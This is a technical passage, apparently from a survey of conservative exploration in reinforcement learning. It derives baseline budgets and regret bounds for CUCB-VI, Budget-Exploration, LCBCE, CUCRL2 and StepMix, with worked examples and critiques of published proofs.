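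The optimistic policy has an upper value $\tilde V_k$ that is at least the optimal value $V^*$ on the good event. If $\Delta_b=V^*-V_b$ is the baseline's gap to the best policy, then the budget an exploratory episode uses is

$$(1-\alpha)V_b-\underline V(\pi_k)\ \le\ \big[\tilde V_k-\underline V(\pi_k)\big]-(\Delta_b+\alpha V_b).$$

The bracket is the distance between the upper and lower values of the same policy. Over $m$ exploratory episodes, the brackets add up to order $\sqrt m$, for the same reason as in the regret proof for UCBVI. The subtracted term adds up to $(\Delta_b+\alpha V_b)m$, which eventually exceeds any multiple of $\sqrt m$. After that, the certified reward from exploration exceeds what the condition requires, and the learner no longer needs the baseline.

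If a policy is not optimistic, the upper value may be below $V^*$, and the inequality above can fail. Optimism therefore limits the budget the learner needs, while safety depends only on the lower bound.

### How large the budget has to be

Yang and colleagues calculate the necessary budget from the regret bound of the exploration algorithm, as in the earlier bandit example. They define the budget of a sequence of policies as the furthest its total value ever falls behind the requirement:

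$$B=\max_m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[(1-\alpha)V_b-V^{\pi_j}\big]=\max_m\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(V^*-V^{\pi_j}\big)-(\Delta_b+\alpha V_b)\,m\Big].$$

The sum on the right is the regret of the exploratory episodes. If it is at most $C\sqrt m$, the bound on the shortfall peaks at $\sqrt m=C/(2(\Delta_b+\alpha V_b))$, which gives the same formula as in a bandit:

$$B\le\frac{C^2}{4(\Delta_b+\alpha V_b)}.$$

Suppose the total reward in an episode is at most 1, the baseline has value 0.6, the best policy has value 0.8, and $C=10$. With $\alpha=0.1$, exploration falls furthest below the required total reward after about 370 episodes, when the shortfall is 96. Each baseline episode earns 0.06 more than required, so the learner needs about 1,600 of them to cover the shortfall. Each also earns 0.2 less than the best policy, so together they add about 320 to the regret.

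| Level $\alpha$ | Budget | Baseline episodes | Added regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78 | 650 | 130 |
| 0.1 | 96 | 1,600 | 320 |
| 0.05 | 109 | 3,600 | 720 |
| 0.01 | 121 | 20,200 | 4,050 |

A stricter condition hardly changes the budget, but playing the baseline builds it up much more slowly. For comparison, exploration alone may lose up to 3,160 over 100,000 episodes, while playing the baseline throughout would lose 20,000.

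A better baseline reduces the loss from satisfying the condition, even though the learner uses the baseline more. If the baseline's value is 0.78 instead of 0.6, exploration has a higher standard to meet, so with $\alpha=0.1$ the learner needs about 3,300 baseline episodes, but these lose only 65 in total.

### Why a lower limit needs more data

The regret bound in this calculation concerns true values, which the learner cannot see. A learner that relies on the test needs a $C$ large enough to cover the sum of the distances between the upper and lower limits on value. That sum is harder to keep small than regret because a lower limit has to hold for a policy the learner chose from its data.

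The upper value requires an accurate estimate only of the expected value of the fixed function $V^*$, but the pessimistic value requires one for $V^{\pi_k}$, which depends on the data. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with probability 0.01, and the learner has tried it 1,000 times. In each of these states, the policy's next action decides whether the rest of the episode is worth 10 or 0. For a policy chosen in advance that gets 10 in half of the states, the estimated expected value has a standard error of 0.16. For a policy that gets 10 exactly in the states that occurred more often than expected, the estimate is too high by about 1.25 on average, roughly eight times that standard error, although both estimates use the same 1,000 observations.

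No sensible learner would choose a policy this way on purpose, but an optimistic policy still depends on the same counts, so the proof has to allow for the worst dependence. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out that, for this reason, methods for evaluating a fixed policy from a batch of data give little or no guarantee when the policy comes from that batch.

Garcelon and colleagues solve the problem by brute force. They bound the L1 error of $\hat p$, which limits the error in the expected value of every function between 0 and $H$ at once. The part of the bonus for transitions is then

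$$H\sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(3SAK/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The factor $S$ appears under the root because the radius has to cover every function. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a monograph, lists both kinds of radius for UCBVI, one proportional to $\sqrt{1/N}$ and the other to $\sqrt{S/N}$. Apart from constants and logarithms, it takes $S$ times as many visits to make the second radius as narrow as the first.

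This factor reappears in the number of baseline episodes. Over $m$ exploratory episodes of $H$ steps, the sum of $1/\sqrt N$ is at most of order $\sqrt{SAHm}$. Multiplying by $H\sqrt S$ gives $\sqrt{S^2AH^3m}$, so $C^2$ is of order $S^2AH^3$. One factor of $S$ comes from the number of state-action pairs and would be there in any case. The other comes from the L1 bound. Garcelon and colleagues' published bound on the number of baseline episodes is larger still, of order

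$$\frac{S^2AH^5}{\alpha V_b(\Delta_b+\alpha V_b)}$$

up to logarithms. Their proof has an extra factor of $H$ in the sum of the bonuses, which becomes $H^2$ after squaring, and the direct calculation doesn't need it. Their regret theorem, as printed, adds the number of baseline episodes to the regret of UCBVI. It should first multiply that number by the loss per baseline episode, as the proof does.

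### A sharper lower limit and its fixed cost

The leading term need not include the extra $\sqrt S$. Li and colleagues face the same problem in StepMix and describe the usual method, which is to separate out a fixed function, as in the proof for UCBVI. If that function is $V^*$, only the difference $V^{\pi_k}-V^*$ still depends on the data, and it shrinks as $\pi_k$ approaches the optimal policy.

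Dann and colleagues use this convergence to compute policy certificates. Before each episode, their algorithm gives an interval for the expected total reward of the policy it is about to play, and an upper limit on how far that reward is from the optimal value. The limit is never smaller than the width of the interval. The certificates are designed to let a person intervene, for instance when a treatment policy isn't guaranteed to give the next patient an acceptable outcome. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that operators deploy a policy only once its certificate falls below a tolerance. A conservative learner also needs the lower end of the interval for its test.

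With high probability, the certificates over $K$ episodes add up to at most order

$$\sqrt{SAH^2K}+S^2AH^3,$$

apart from logarithms. In a long run the second term hardly matters for regret, because the first one outgrows it. It matters a great deal for the budget. The maximum of $C\sqrt m+C'-(\Delta_b+\alpha V_b)m$ is $C^2/(4(\Delta_b+\alpha V_b))+C'$, so the learner has to save up the whole constant $C'$ however long the run is.

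The table compares the number of baseline episodes for a process with 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps. The baseline has value 12, the best policy has value 16, and $\alpha=0.1$. The figures ignore constants and logarithms, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Lower limits | Bound on the sum of distances | Baseline episodes |
|---|---|---|
| CUCB-VI, published proof | $\sqrt{S^2AH^5m}$ | 64 million |
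| CUCB-VI, bonuses added directly | $\sqrt{S^2AH^3m}$ | 160,000 |
| Policy certificates | $\sqrt{SAH^2m}+S^2AH^3$ | 3.3 million |
| Policy certificates, leading term only | $\sqrt{SAH^2m}$ | 800 |

By these bounds, a learner needs fewer baseline episodes with the crude L1 limits than with the sharper certificates. The certificates may do better in practice than their bound suggests. If both limits hold on the good event, the learner can calculate both and use the higher one.

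Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCB-VI on a three-by-four grid with a goal, a trap and episodes of ten steps. The baseline walks around the trap and moves partly at random near the goal. With $\alpha=0.05$, ordinary UCBVI violated the condition 83% of the time in the first 300 episodes, a tenth of the run. This shows the risk of unconstrained exploration but is weak evidence about the published bonuses. With $\delta=0.1$, those bonuses would subtract at least 11 over ten steps from a total reward of at most 10, even if a single state-action pair had received all 30,000 visits of the run. No pessimistic value could have risen above zero, so the experiment presumably used narrower intervals.

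### Saving up first or testing as you go

A learner that knows $V_b$ and $\Delta_b$ can do without lower limits. Yang and colleagues' Budget-Exploration plays the baseline until it has saved the necessary budget, then runs an ordinary exploration algorithm and never checks the condition again. If the regret of that algorithm after $m$ episodes is at most $C\sqrt m$ for every $m$, the total regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order

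$$C\sqrt K+\frac{C^2\Delta_b}{\alpha V_b(\Delta_b+\alpha V_b)},$$

up to logarithms. (The algorithm as printed saves $C^2/(\Delta_b+\alpha V_b)$, four times as much as the calculation requires. In the example with $C=10$ and $\alpha=0.1$, that means about 6,400 baseline episodes instead of 1,600.)

Yang and colleagues suggest UCBVI with the Bernstein bonus as the exploration algorithm, with $C^2$ of order $SAH^3$. But its regret bound also has an additive term quadratic in $S$, so the bound doesn't have the form $C\sqrt m$ in short runs, and the budget has to cover the extra term. For UCBVI with the Hoeffding bonus, Drago and colleagues give an additive term of $\frac83eH^2S^2AL^2$. With the values and episode length from the table, this term takes up more of the budget than the leading term once there are more than about 100 states. The modified MVP algorithm, whose regret bound has no burn-in,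 satisfies the $C\sqrt m$ assumption up to logarithmic factors.

The constants in the regret bound are a more immediate obstacle. Budget-Exploration relies entirely on the bound because it doesn't use the results of exploration to decide when to explore. For the ten-state process in the table with $\delta=0.001$, the bound of Drago and colleagues would require about 20 billion baseline episodes before the first exploratory one, while a learner with a test can start exploring after nine baseline episodes.

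When $\Delta_b$ is unknown, Yang and colleagues use LCBCE (lower confidence bound for conservative exploration). It combines any exploration algorithm with a test like that of CUCB-VI. CUCB-VI keeps the pessimistic value that it calculated when it first played a policy, so an early policy may count as zero forever. LCBCE calculates the lower limits of all past exploratory policies again with the current data. A learner that kept the higher of the old and new limits would pass the test at least as often as one that kept only the old limits, so the old bound on baseline episodes would still apply. (The inequality in the printed pseudocode of LCBCE is wrong, since a larger budget would make exploration less likely. The condition in the paper's text is the correct one.)

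If the regret and the total distance between true values and lower limits are each at most $C\sqrt m$, then $2C$ replaces $C$ in the budget formula. Not knowing $\Delta_b$ therefore makes the budget up to four times as large, but doesn't change the rate of the regret bound.

However, Yang and colleagues don't establish the second condition for MDPs with finitely many states. They obtain lower limits from UCBVI by subtracting the bonus, but their recursion takes the maximum over actions at each step. This gives a lower limit on the optimal value, which may be higher than the value of the learner's policy. Suppose an episode has one step and two actions. The learner knows that the mean reward is between 0.5 and 0.6 for action A, and between 0.1 and 0.9 for action B. The optimistic policy takes B, whose true mean is 0.2. The recursion returns 0.5, the lower limit for A, so the test uses a value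 more than twice what the policy earns on average.

Replacing the maximum with the policy's action, as in CUCB-VI, makes the lower limit valid but brings back the problem of a value function chosen from the data. The claim that LCBCE reaches the rate with $C^2=SAH^3$ in these MDPs therefore needs a further argument about lower limits. Budget-Exploration is unaffected.

### Can a learner manage with less?

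Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound by reversing the budget calculation. Suppose that for every unconstrained algorithm there is a process on which it loses at least $\xi\sqrt m$ in $m$ episodes. If a conservative algorithm plays the baseline at least $\xi^2/(\alpha V_b(\Delta_b+\alpha V_b))$ times, it loses $\Delta_b$ in each of those episodes.

If it plays the baseline less often, the proof looks at the exploratory episodes alone and treats them as an unconstrained algorithm. On some process, after $m=\xi^2/(4(\Delta_b+\alpha V_b)^2)$ of these episodes, their total value is at least $\xi^2/(4(\Delta_b+\alpha V_b))$ below the requirement. Only baseline episodes can make up the difference, at $\alpha V_b$ each. The number of baseline episodes is therefore at least of the same order in both cases, and the regret is at least of order

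$$\max\Big\{\xi\sqrt K,\ \frac{\xi^2\Delta_b}{\alpha V_b(\Delta_b+\alpha V_b)}\Big\}$$

once $K$ is large enough. For MDPs whose transitions can change with the step, $\xi^2$ is of order $SAH^3$. This has the same form as the upper bound for Budget-Exploration, and it is lower than the published term for CUCB-VI by a factor of $SH^2$.

The argument treats the exploratory episodes as a separate algorithm, which is valid only if the baseline episodes provide no information. Yang and colleagues ensure this in their appendix by assuming that the baseline gives a fixed reward and ends the episode at once. An actual baseline policy moves through the process, so the learner observes rewards and transitions. A learner that uses these data may explore with far less regret than an unconstrained algorithm that starts with no data.

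Suppose each episode is a single choice between two actions with mean rewards 0.8 and 0.4, and the baseline picks between them with a fair coin. The baseline's value is 0.6, which is 0.2 below the better action. After about 210 baseline episodes, the learner has about 105 samples of each action and can identify the better one with an error probability of 0.001. By then it has lost about 42 in expected reward compared with always choosing the better action, and it can switch to that action permanently. It never needed any budget, so it would satisfy the condition even with $\alpha=0$, but the lower bound grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

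The bound is still correct for the worst kind of baseline, which can occur in an ordinary MDP. For example, the starting state might have an extra action that leads to a waiting state, where every action gives the same known reward until the episode ends. A baseline that always takes this action reveals nothing about the rest of the process. Most baselines reveal more than this one but less than the coin toss. A deterministic policy provides data about the state-action pairs it visits, but none about the actions it never takes.

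Other work explicitly assumes that the baseline is informative. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* requires a bandit baseline to cover every action so that its observations help the learner, and warns that a conservative method's guarantee may not hold in a setting with different feedback. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) notes that methods that learn an improved policy only from the baseline's data implicitly need the baseline to explore enough. The lower bound of Yang and colleagues does not settle how much regret is necessary when the baseline explores only part of the process.

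## How is the baseline guarantee certified without resets?

With fixed-length episodes, every policy starts in the same state and runs for a known number of steps. Without resets, a policy starts wherever the last one stopped, and the length of a UCRL2 phase isn't known beforehand. CUCRL2, the conservative version of UCRL2 by Garcelon and colleagues, therefore computes the optimistic policy before each phase and tests whether that policy would keep the learner above the requirement from any starting state and for any possible phase length. If the test fails, the learner follows the baseline for that phase.

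### The pessimistic gain

To find the least that the optimistic policy $\pi$ could earn per step, CUCRL2 runs extended value iteration a second time. The policy fixes the actions, and minima over the confidence set replace the maxima:

$$u_{i+1}(s)=\min\tilde r(s,\pi(s))+\min_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,u_i(s').$$

The inner minimum shifts probability towards the state with the lowest value, and the iteration uses the same stopping rule as the optimistic one. The pessimistic gain $\underline g$ is the midpoint between the largest and smallest of the final increases $u_{i+1}(s)-u_i(s)$, and the last values serve as the pessimistic bias $\underline h$.

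For the machine with full repairs, known rewards and L1 radii of 0.1, the optimistic gain was $11/12$. The pessimistic calculation shifts 0.05 of probability the other way, so the breakdown probability rises to 0.15 and the repair probability falls to 0.45. The pessimistic gain is then 0.75, compared with a true gain of 0.83.

### What a change of policy costs

A low starting state can make a policy earn less than its gain for a while. When the iteration stops with a planning error of $\varepsilon$, the pessimistic values satisfy

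$$\underline h(s)+\underline g\le r(s,\pi(s))+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,\underline h(s')+\varepsilon$$

in every state, provided the true model is in the confidence set. Adding this up over $t$ steps cancels all the bias terms except the first and last, so from any starting state

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t}r_i\Big]\ge t(\underline g-\varepsilon)-\mathrm{sp}(\underline h).$$

If we ignore $\varepsilon$, this certifies an expectation of at least 73.3 over 100 steps of full repairs. The true expectation is 83.6 when starting from the running state and 81.9 when starting from the broken one.

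CUCRL2 subtracts one span for every phase, even though it observes the state at the start of the phase, because the condition it has to satisfy averages over repeated runs of the same list of policies. In another run, the machine might be broken at that step.

Each separate baseline phase also reduces the budget by the baseline's span. In the inventory problem, the baseline has a gain of 0.565 and a span of 0.651. With $\alpha=0.05$, each baseline step adds $0.05\times0.565=0.028$ to the budget, so a phase needs about 23 steps to offset that reduction. With $\alpha=0.01$, it needs about 115.

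### Why the learner limits the length of a phase

Let $T_j$ be the length of phase $j$, $g_b$ the baseline's gain and $h_b$ its bias, both of which Garcelon and colleagues assume to be known. The lower limits on the separate phases add up to a lower limit on the learner's total. The baseline's total over the same steps is at most $g_b$ per step plus one span. The conservative condition therefore holds if

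$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big[T_j\big(\underline g_j-\varepsilon_j-(1-\alpha)g_b\big)-\mathrm{sp}(\underline h_j)\Big]\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sp}(h_b).$$

For a baseline phase, $g_b$ and $h_b$ replace the pessimistic quantities and there is no planning error.

The learner has to check this before phase $k$ begins, when it doesn't know $T_k$. UCRL2's doubling rule bounds the phase length only loosely, because a phase that starts at step 10,000 can run for up to about 10,000 more steps. If the certified gain is 0.1 below the requirement, the learner would need a reserve of 1,000 for a phase that might end after five steps.

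CUCRL2 therefore adds a second stopping rule, which Garcelon and colleagues take from a 2017 posterior-sampling algorithm. Under this rule, a phase may last at most one step longer than the previous one. If the previous phase had 150 steps, the new one has at most 151, and the reserve in the example falls to about 15.

The contribution of the new phase is proportional to its length, so the worst case is either the longest possible phase or one with no steps. If the certified gain is below $(1-\alpha)g_b$, the test assumes the longest possible phase, $T_{k-1}+1$ steps. If the gain is above, the test assumes no steps, because additional steps can only help. Passing the test therefore certifies the condition at every step of the phase, whenever it ends.

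The preprint by Garcelon and colleagues has $g_b$ in this test where the derivation gives $(1-\alpha)g_b$ for past phases, and it omits the span of the policy under test. Under the printed test, a baseline phase would change the budget by $T_j(g_b-g_b)-\mathrm{sp}(h_b)$, which is never positive, so a learner whose baseline has positive span would never explore. These are probably errors in presentation, because the inequality that opens their proof of the bound on baseline play includes both the factor $(1-\alpha)$ and the span.

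A learner that doesn't know $g_b$ can use an upper bound on it to set the requirement and a lower bound to count the reward from baseline phases. Garcelon and colleagues call this very pessimistic. If the learner knows only that $g_b$ lies between 0.55 and 0.58, then with $\alpha=0.05$ the requirement is 0.551 per step and the baseline's certified gain is 0.55, so following the baseline builds no budget.

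### Does the test cover a return to the baseline?

When the test fails, the learner returns to the baseline, possibly from a bad state. The stress test on the machine showed that the budget can then keep falling for several steps. CUCRL2 doesn't explicitly reserve any budget for this decline, and the published proof doesn't cover it.

The test nevertheless leaves enough room, with one small correction. The first phase is always a baseline phase, since the learner has no budget and no data at the start. Suppose the learner has followed the baseline in $m$ separate stretches, then explores, and is now in its next baseline stretch. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the states in which stretch $i$ starts and ends, and let $z$ be the state the baseline would have reached by now on its own. The baseline's bias enters the difference between the learner's total and the requirement as

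$$\alpha h_b(x_1)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E[h_b(z)]+\sum_{i=2}^{m+1}\mathbb E[h_b(x_i)]-\sum_{i=1}^{m+1}\mathbb E[h_b(y_i)].$$

The first term has only the factor $\alpha$ because the learner and the baseline start in the same state, so most of the starting bias cancels. If we shift the bias so that its minimum is zero, the whole expression is at least $-(m+1)\,\mathrm{sp}(h_b)$.

The last successful test has already subtracted at least $m$ spans for the earlier stretches and $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sp}(h_b)$ for the comparison with the baseline. That leaves a gap of at most $\alpha\,\mathrm{sp}(h_b)$, or 0.03 in the inventory problem. The printed test removes this gap by subtracting the full $\mathrm{sp}(h_b)$ for the comparison.

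For the machine, suppose the baseline is full repairs, $\alpha=0.1$ and the learner knows the model exactly. A policy that runs the stress test whenever the machine works has a gain of $1/3$ and a span of $2/3$. Even for a phase of one step, the check that uses the full span requires a certified surplus of $0.42+0.67+1.67\approx2.75$, whereas recovering from one stress test took a reserve of $1.04$.

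This argument needs only one charge per stretch of baseline play, while CUCRL2 makes one per phase. The difference is large early in a run, when phases are short. Suppose the phases in the inventory problem last 1, 2, 3 steps and so on, the fastest growth the rule allows, and that the first policy the learner would try still has a pessimistic gain of zero. With $\alpha=0.05$, the first test passes after 3,655 baseline steps if there is a charge for every phase, but after 861 if there is a single charge for the whole stretch.

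### Why the process has to be ergodic

UCRL2 needs only a communicating process, but Garcelon and colleagues assume an ergodic one, where every policy keeps returning to every state. They need this assumption for the lower limits, because an optimistic learner stops visiting regions it has found to be poor. If the process isn't ergodic, the learner may then have too little data to rule out very bad outcomes there.

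Suppose staying in room A earns 1 per step, staying in room B earns 0.5 and crossing earns nothing. The optimistic policy is "go to room A and stay". The learner has spent a million steps in room A and crossed back from room B only a few dozen times. At step 2,000,000, with $\delta=0.001$, the L1 radius for staying in room A is 0.025, so the confidence set includes models where the learner slips into room B with probability 1.3% per step. The confidence set for crossing back still contains every distribution, because its radius exceeds 2 until the learner has crossed back about 160 times.

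In the worst model, then, the learner soon enters room B and never leaves, so the pessimistic gain is 0, even though the policy actually earns 1 at every step. More time in room A reduces the probability of a slip but never to zero, so the pessimistic gain stays at 0. This is the reverse of the unreachable "overdrive" state. Exploration keeps using up the budget, and the learner must keep returning to the baseline unless the baseline happens to supply the missing data.

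The learner's safety doesn't depend on ergodicity in the same way. On the good event, the pessimistic iteration gives a valid lower limit whenever it stops, even if that limit is useless. If the baseline is known and its gain is the same from every state, ergodicity ensures that the limits eventually become tight enough for the learner to explore freely.

### The worst-case diameter

Even in an ergodic process, a policy may take a very long time to reach some states. This is why the worst-case diameter appears in the bounds:

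$$\Upsilon=\max_{s\neq s'}\max_{\pi}\mathbb E\big[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\big].$$

The optimistic values have a span of at most $D$ because the learner may choose the fastest policy for the walk from the worst state to the best. The pessimistic values allow no such choice. The policy is fixed and only the model can vary, so the argument runs in the opposite direction. Starting in the best state, the worst-case model can at least copy the true transitions until the process reaches the worst state. On the way it pays out at most 1 per step. The best state is therefore worth at most that travel time more than the worst, and since the policy could be any policy, the only general limit is

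$$\mathrm{sp}(\underline h)\le\Upsilon.$$

The two diameters can differ enormously. Consider a corridor of ten rooms where a learner picks a direction, then moves one room that way with probability 0.9 and one room the other way with probability 0.1. Walls block movement past the ends. The fastest policy takes about 11 steps on average to get from one end to the other, while a policy that always heads the wrong way takes about 545 million.

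But $\Upsilon$, like $D$ in UCRL2, appears only in the analysis. The test uses the spans that the learner computes, which may be far smaller. A policy that always moves left almost never reaches the right end of the corridor, but if the rewards there are similar to those elsewhere, its bias hardly varies across states.

### How much baseline play is necessary?

Garcelon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number $N_b$ of steps on which the learner follows the baseline is at most of order

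$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}\,\big(D+\Upsilon+\mathrm{sp}(h_b)\big)}{\alpha g_b}+\frac{S^2A(D+\Upsilon)^2}{(\alpha g_b)^2},$$

up to logarithms. The regret is then at most of order

$$DS\sqrt{AT}+(g^*-g_b)N_b+\max\{1,\mathrm{sp}(h_b)\}\sqrt{SAT}.$$

The first term is the regret of UCRL2, and the second is the loss from following an inferior policy. The third covers policy changes and chance variation during baseline phases. CUCRL2 keeps the data it collects while following the baseline. This doesn't worsen the first term, because additional visits only narrow the confidence sets.

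The total still grows like $\sqrt T$, as it does for UCRL2, so Garcelon and colleagues conclude that being conservative doesn't prevent efficient learning. They also observe that conservative exploration seems harder here than in a bandit, where the amount of baseline play stays bounded, or with fixed-length episodes, where it grows logarithmically.

The $\sqrt T$ in the bound on $N_b$ comes mainly from the rule on phase lengths. If phase $k$ lasts at most $k$ steps, a run of a million steps needs at least 1,414 phases. For a process with two states and two actions, the published limit is about 10,500 phases, compared with 83 for UCRL2. Each phase adds a penalty of one span to the test, so the total penalty grows like the square root of the number of steps. Randomness in the transitions and planning errors add terms that grow at the same rate.

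The budget from following the baseline, however, grows in proportion to the number of steps. The table shows both quantities for the inventory problem with $\alpha=0.05$, assuming that the learner follows the baseline throughout, each phase is one step longer than the last, and every phase contributes its own span.

| Steps | Phases | Budget before charges | Span charges | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
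| 276 | 23 | 7.8 | 15.0 | −7.2 |
| 1,081 | 46 | 30.5 | 29.9 | 0.6 |
| 10,011 | 141 | 283 | 92 | 191 |
| 70,125 | 374 | 1,981 | 243 | 1,738 |

The charges thus matter early in a run and become minor later. The published proof misses this because it looks at the last baseline phase but bounds several of the terms by their size at the end of the run. Let $X$ be the number of steps before that last baseline phase. The number of phases up to then is at most of order $\sqrt{SAX}$, and the planning errors also add up to order $\sqrt X$. Azuma's inequality limits the effect of luck to order $\sqrt X$ as well, at every step simultaneously, if the learner accepts a slightly larger logarithm. The test could fail at that point only if

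$$\alpha g_bX\le C\sqrt X,\qquad\text{so}\qquad X\le\frac{C^2}{(\alpha g_b)^2},$$

where $C$ is of order $(D+\Upsilon)S\sqrt A$ up to logarithms, assuming that the baseline's span is no larger than $\Upsilon$. All baseline play is over soon after step $X$. It therefore grows only logarithmically with $T$, as it does with fixed-length episodes, and the first term of the published bound is unnecessary.

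The second term remains, and it is large. Suppose the baseline is the machine with half capacity, which has a gain of 0.75 and a span of 2.5, and $\alpha=0.1$. Both diameters are 10. Without constants and logarithms, the second term is about 570,000 steps. With the published constants, $\delta=0.001$ and a run of a billion steps, it is about two billion, and the $\sqrt T$ term adds 1.7 billion. Neither figure is a useful estimate of how much this learner would rely on the baseline.

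The proof also understates the advantage of exploring. It replaces $g_b$ with the larger $g^*$ when it compares exploratory phases with the baseline, which removes the gap between the two from the denominator. With fixed-length episodes, by contrast, a large gap reduced the budget that exploration needs. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether ergodicity and the dependence on $\Upsilon$ are unavoidable for conservative exploration without resets.

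### The inventory experiment

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on the inventory problem with uniformly distributed demand and averaged the results over 100 runs of 70,000 steps. Following the baseline throughout such a run would lose about 2,660.

At first, the regret of CUCRL2 grew exactly as fast as the baseline's, because the learner had no budget to do anything but follow the baseline. The learner then alternated between exploration and the baseline, and finally behaved like UCRL2. A larger $\alpha$ shortened the initial stretch. Over the first 15,000 steps, CUCRL2 never violated the condition at any level of $\alpha$ tested. Unconstrained UCRL2 violated it a significant share of the time, most often when $\alpha$ was small, but its regret settled sooner.

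Unlike the algorithm in the proof, the tested one re-evaluated all past policies with the current data at the start of each phase, which can greatly change the budget. Suppose the learner tried a policy for 50 steps when its pessimistic gain was still zero. With $\alpha=0.05$, this uses 27 units of budget, which take about 950 baseline steps to accumulate. If later data show that the policy has a gain of at least 0.5, re-evaluation reduces the amount used to about 2 units.

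New evaluations remain valid lower limits, so the baseline guarantee still holds, but they break the proof of the bound on baseline play. That proof treats the effects of luck as a martingale, which requires each phase's pessimistic bias to depend only on data from before that phase. As with fixed-length episodes, keeping the higher of the old and new limits for each past phase would restore the bound.

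The confidence sets in the experiment were probably also narrower than those of UCRL2. With $\delta=0.1$, seven stock levels and up to seven order sizes, the published formula gives a reward radius of 0.08 for a pair with 10,000 visits, if rewards lie between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0.05$, even the optimal policy's gain of 0.603 is only 0.066 above the requirement. With this radius, a learner that spread its 70,000 steps evenly over the stock levels could not have certified that policy by the end of the run, so it would never have started to behave like UCRL2. Garcelon and colleagues allow for empirical Bernstein intervals, which would be much tighter here if the rewards vary little.

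### Constraints on a long-run average

We can also write the baseline requirement as a constraint on average cost. In an average-reward constrained MDP, each step has a reward $r$ and a cost $c$, and the learner must keep the long-run average cost at or below a limit $\tau$. Setting $c=-r$ and $\tau=-(1-\alpha)g_b$ requires the gain to be at least $(1-\alpha)g_b$.

Guarantees for these problems usually limit the total violation after $T$ steps, $\sum_t\big(c(s_t,a_t)-\tau\big)$. A learner may therefore break the limit early and make up for it later, which the conservative condition forbids. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (2022) offsets early violations by aiming at a stricter limit, $\tau-\varepsilon$. This requires a policy whose average cost $c^0$ is strictly below $\tau$. In a short run, the margin $\tau-c^0$ may be too small for the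 stricter limit. The violation then cannot exceed the length of the run, which is at most of order $1/(\tau-c^0)^2$, apart from factors for the size of the process and how quickly the effect of its starting state fades. For a baseline policy the margin is $\alpha g_b$, so the factor $1/(\alpha g_b)^2$ appears here as it does in the bound for CUCRL2. Here it limits how far the learner may fall behind, while in CUCRL2 it limits how long the learner has to stay with the baseline.

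*Markov Decision Processes with Long-Term Average Constraints* (2021) uses posterior sampling. In each phase, the learner follows a policy that satisfies the constraints in a sampled model. The policy can still violate them in the true process because the two differ, and the learner cannot rule this out beforehand. The paper tests the method on a queue where the learner controls both arrivals and service.

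Changing policy also adds to regret and violation in policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters step by step. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) splits both quantities into two parts. One depends on the gains of the policies, and the other on how much the bias differs between the first and last states of each phase. CUCRL2's analysis uses the full span to bound the second part. But if successive policies have nearly the same bias, the differences largely cancel from one phase to the next, as they do when the baseline runs for several phases in a row. *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows that the average change in gain between its successive policies shrinks as $T$ grows, and uses this in its bounds. CUCRL2's analysis can't rely on such gradual change, because an optimistic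 learner can switch to a very different policy after a few new observations.

For finite processes, the same paper reports that the best known regret for methods that don't estimate a model grew like $T^{1/2}$ without constraints and like $T^{5/6}$ with them. Ignoring constants, regret after a million steps would be 1,000 without constraints and 100,000 with them. Constraints don't worsen the rate for CUCRL2, but it has to estimate a model and be given a safe policy at the start.

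## Can every single episode be kept above the threshold?

CUCB-VI and CUCRL2 both build up a budget while following the baseline, then use it to explore. That budget doesn't help under the per-episode condition of Li and colleagues, which requires the policy $\pi_k$ of every episode $k$ to have a value of at least $\gamma$. In any one episode, the learner can give up only the margin $\kappa=V_b-\gamma$ plus any improvement on the baseline it can already certify.

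The margin has to be positive. Suppose $\gamma=V_b$, and the best policy starts with an action that the baseline never takes. The learner has no data on this action, so it can't rule out that the rest of the episode is worth nothing. Unless it has certified an improvement elsewhere, any policy that might take the action has a pessimistic value below $\gamma$. The learner can then only play the baseline, and it loses $\Delta_b$ in every episode.

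### Between the baseline and the optimistic policy

Before each episode, StepMix computes an optimistic policy as UCBVI does, with a Bernstein bonus. It then builds $H+1$ candidate policies. Candidate $\pi^{(j)}$ follows the baseline for the first $j$ steps and the optimistic policy for the rest, so $\pi^{(H)}$ is the baseline and $\pi^{(0)}$ is the optimistic policy. StepMix computes a pessimistic value $\underline V^{(j)}$ for each candidate and finds the smallest $j$ for which this value is at least $\gamma$.

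Suppose episodes have four steps, the baseline's value is 3 and $\gamma=2.5$.

| Baseline steps $j$ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic value | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Candidate $\pi^{(2)}$ passes with 0.2 to spare, and $\pi^{(1)}$ fails. StepMix uses up the 0.2 by mixing the two. At step 2, the only step where they differ, it follows the optimistic policy with probability

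$$\rho=\frac{\underline V^{(j)}-\gamma}{\underline V^{(j)}-\underline V^{(j-1)}}=\frac{2.7-2.5}{2.7-2.2}=0.4,$$

and the baseline otherwise. The certified value of the mixture is $0.6\times2.7+0.4\times2.2=2.5$, which is exactly $\gamma$.

If $\pi^{(0)}$ passes, the learner plays the optimistic policy unmixed. If no candidate passes, it plays the baseline, which is safe by assumption. The second case is normal at the start of a run, because StepMix isn't given the baseline's value $V_b$ and has to estimate it first. A learner given $V_b$, as CUCB-VI is, could start mixing in the first episode.

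### Why the neighbours' values can be averaged

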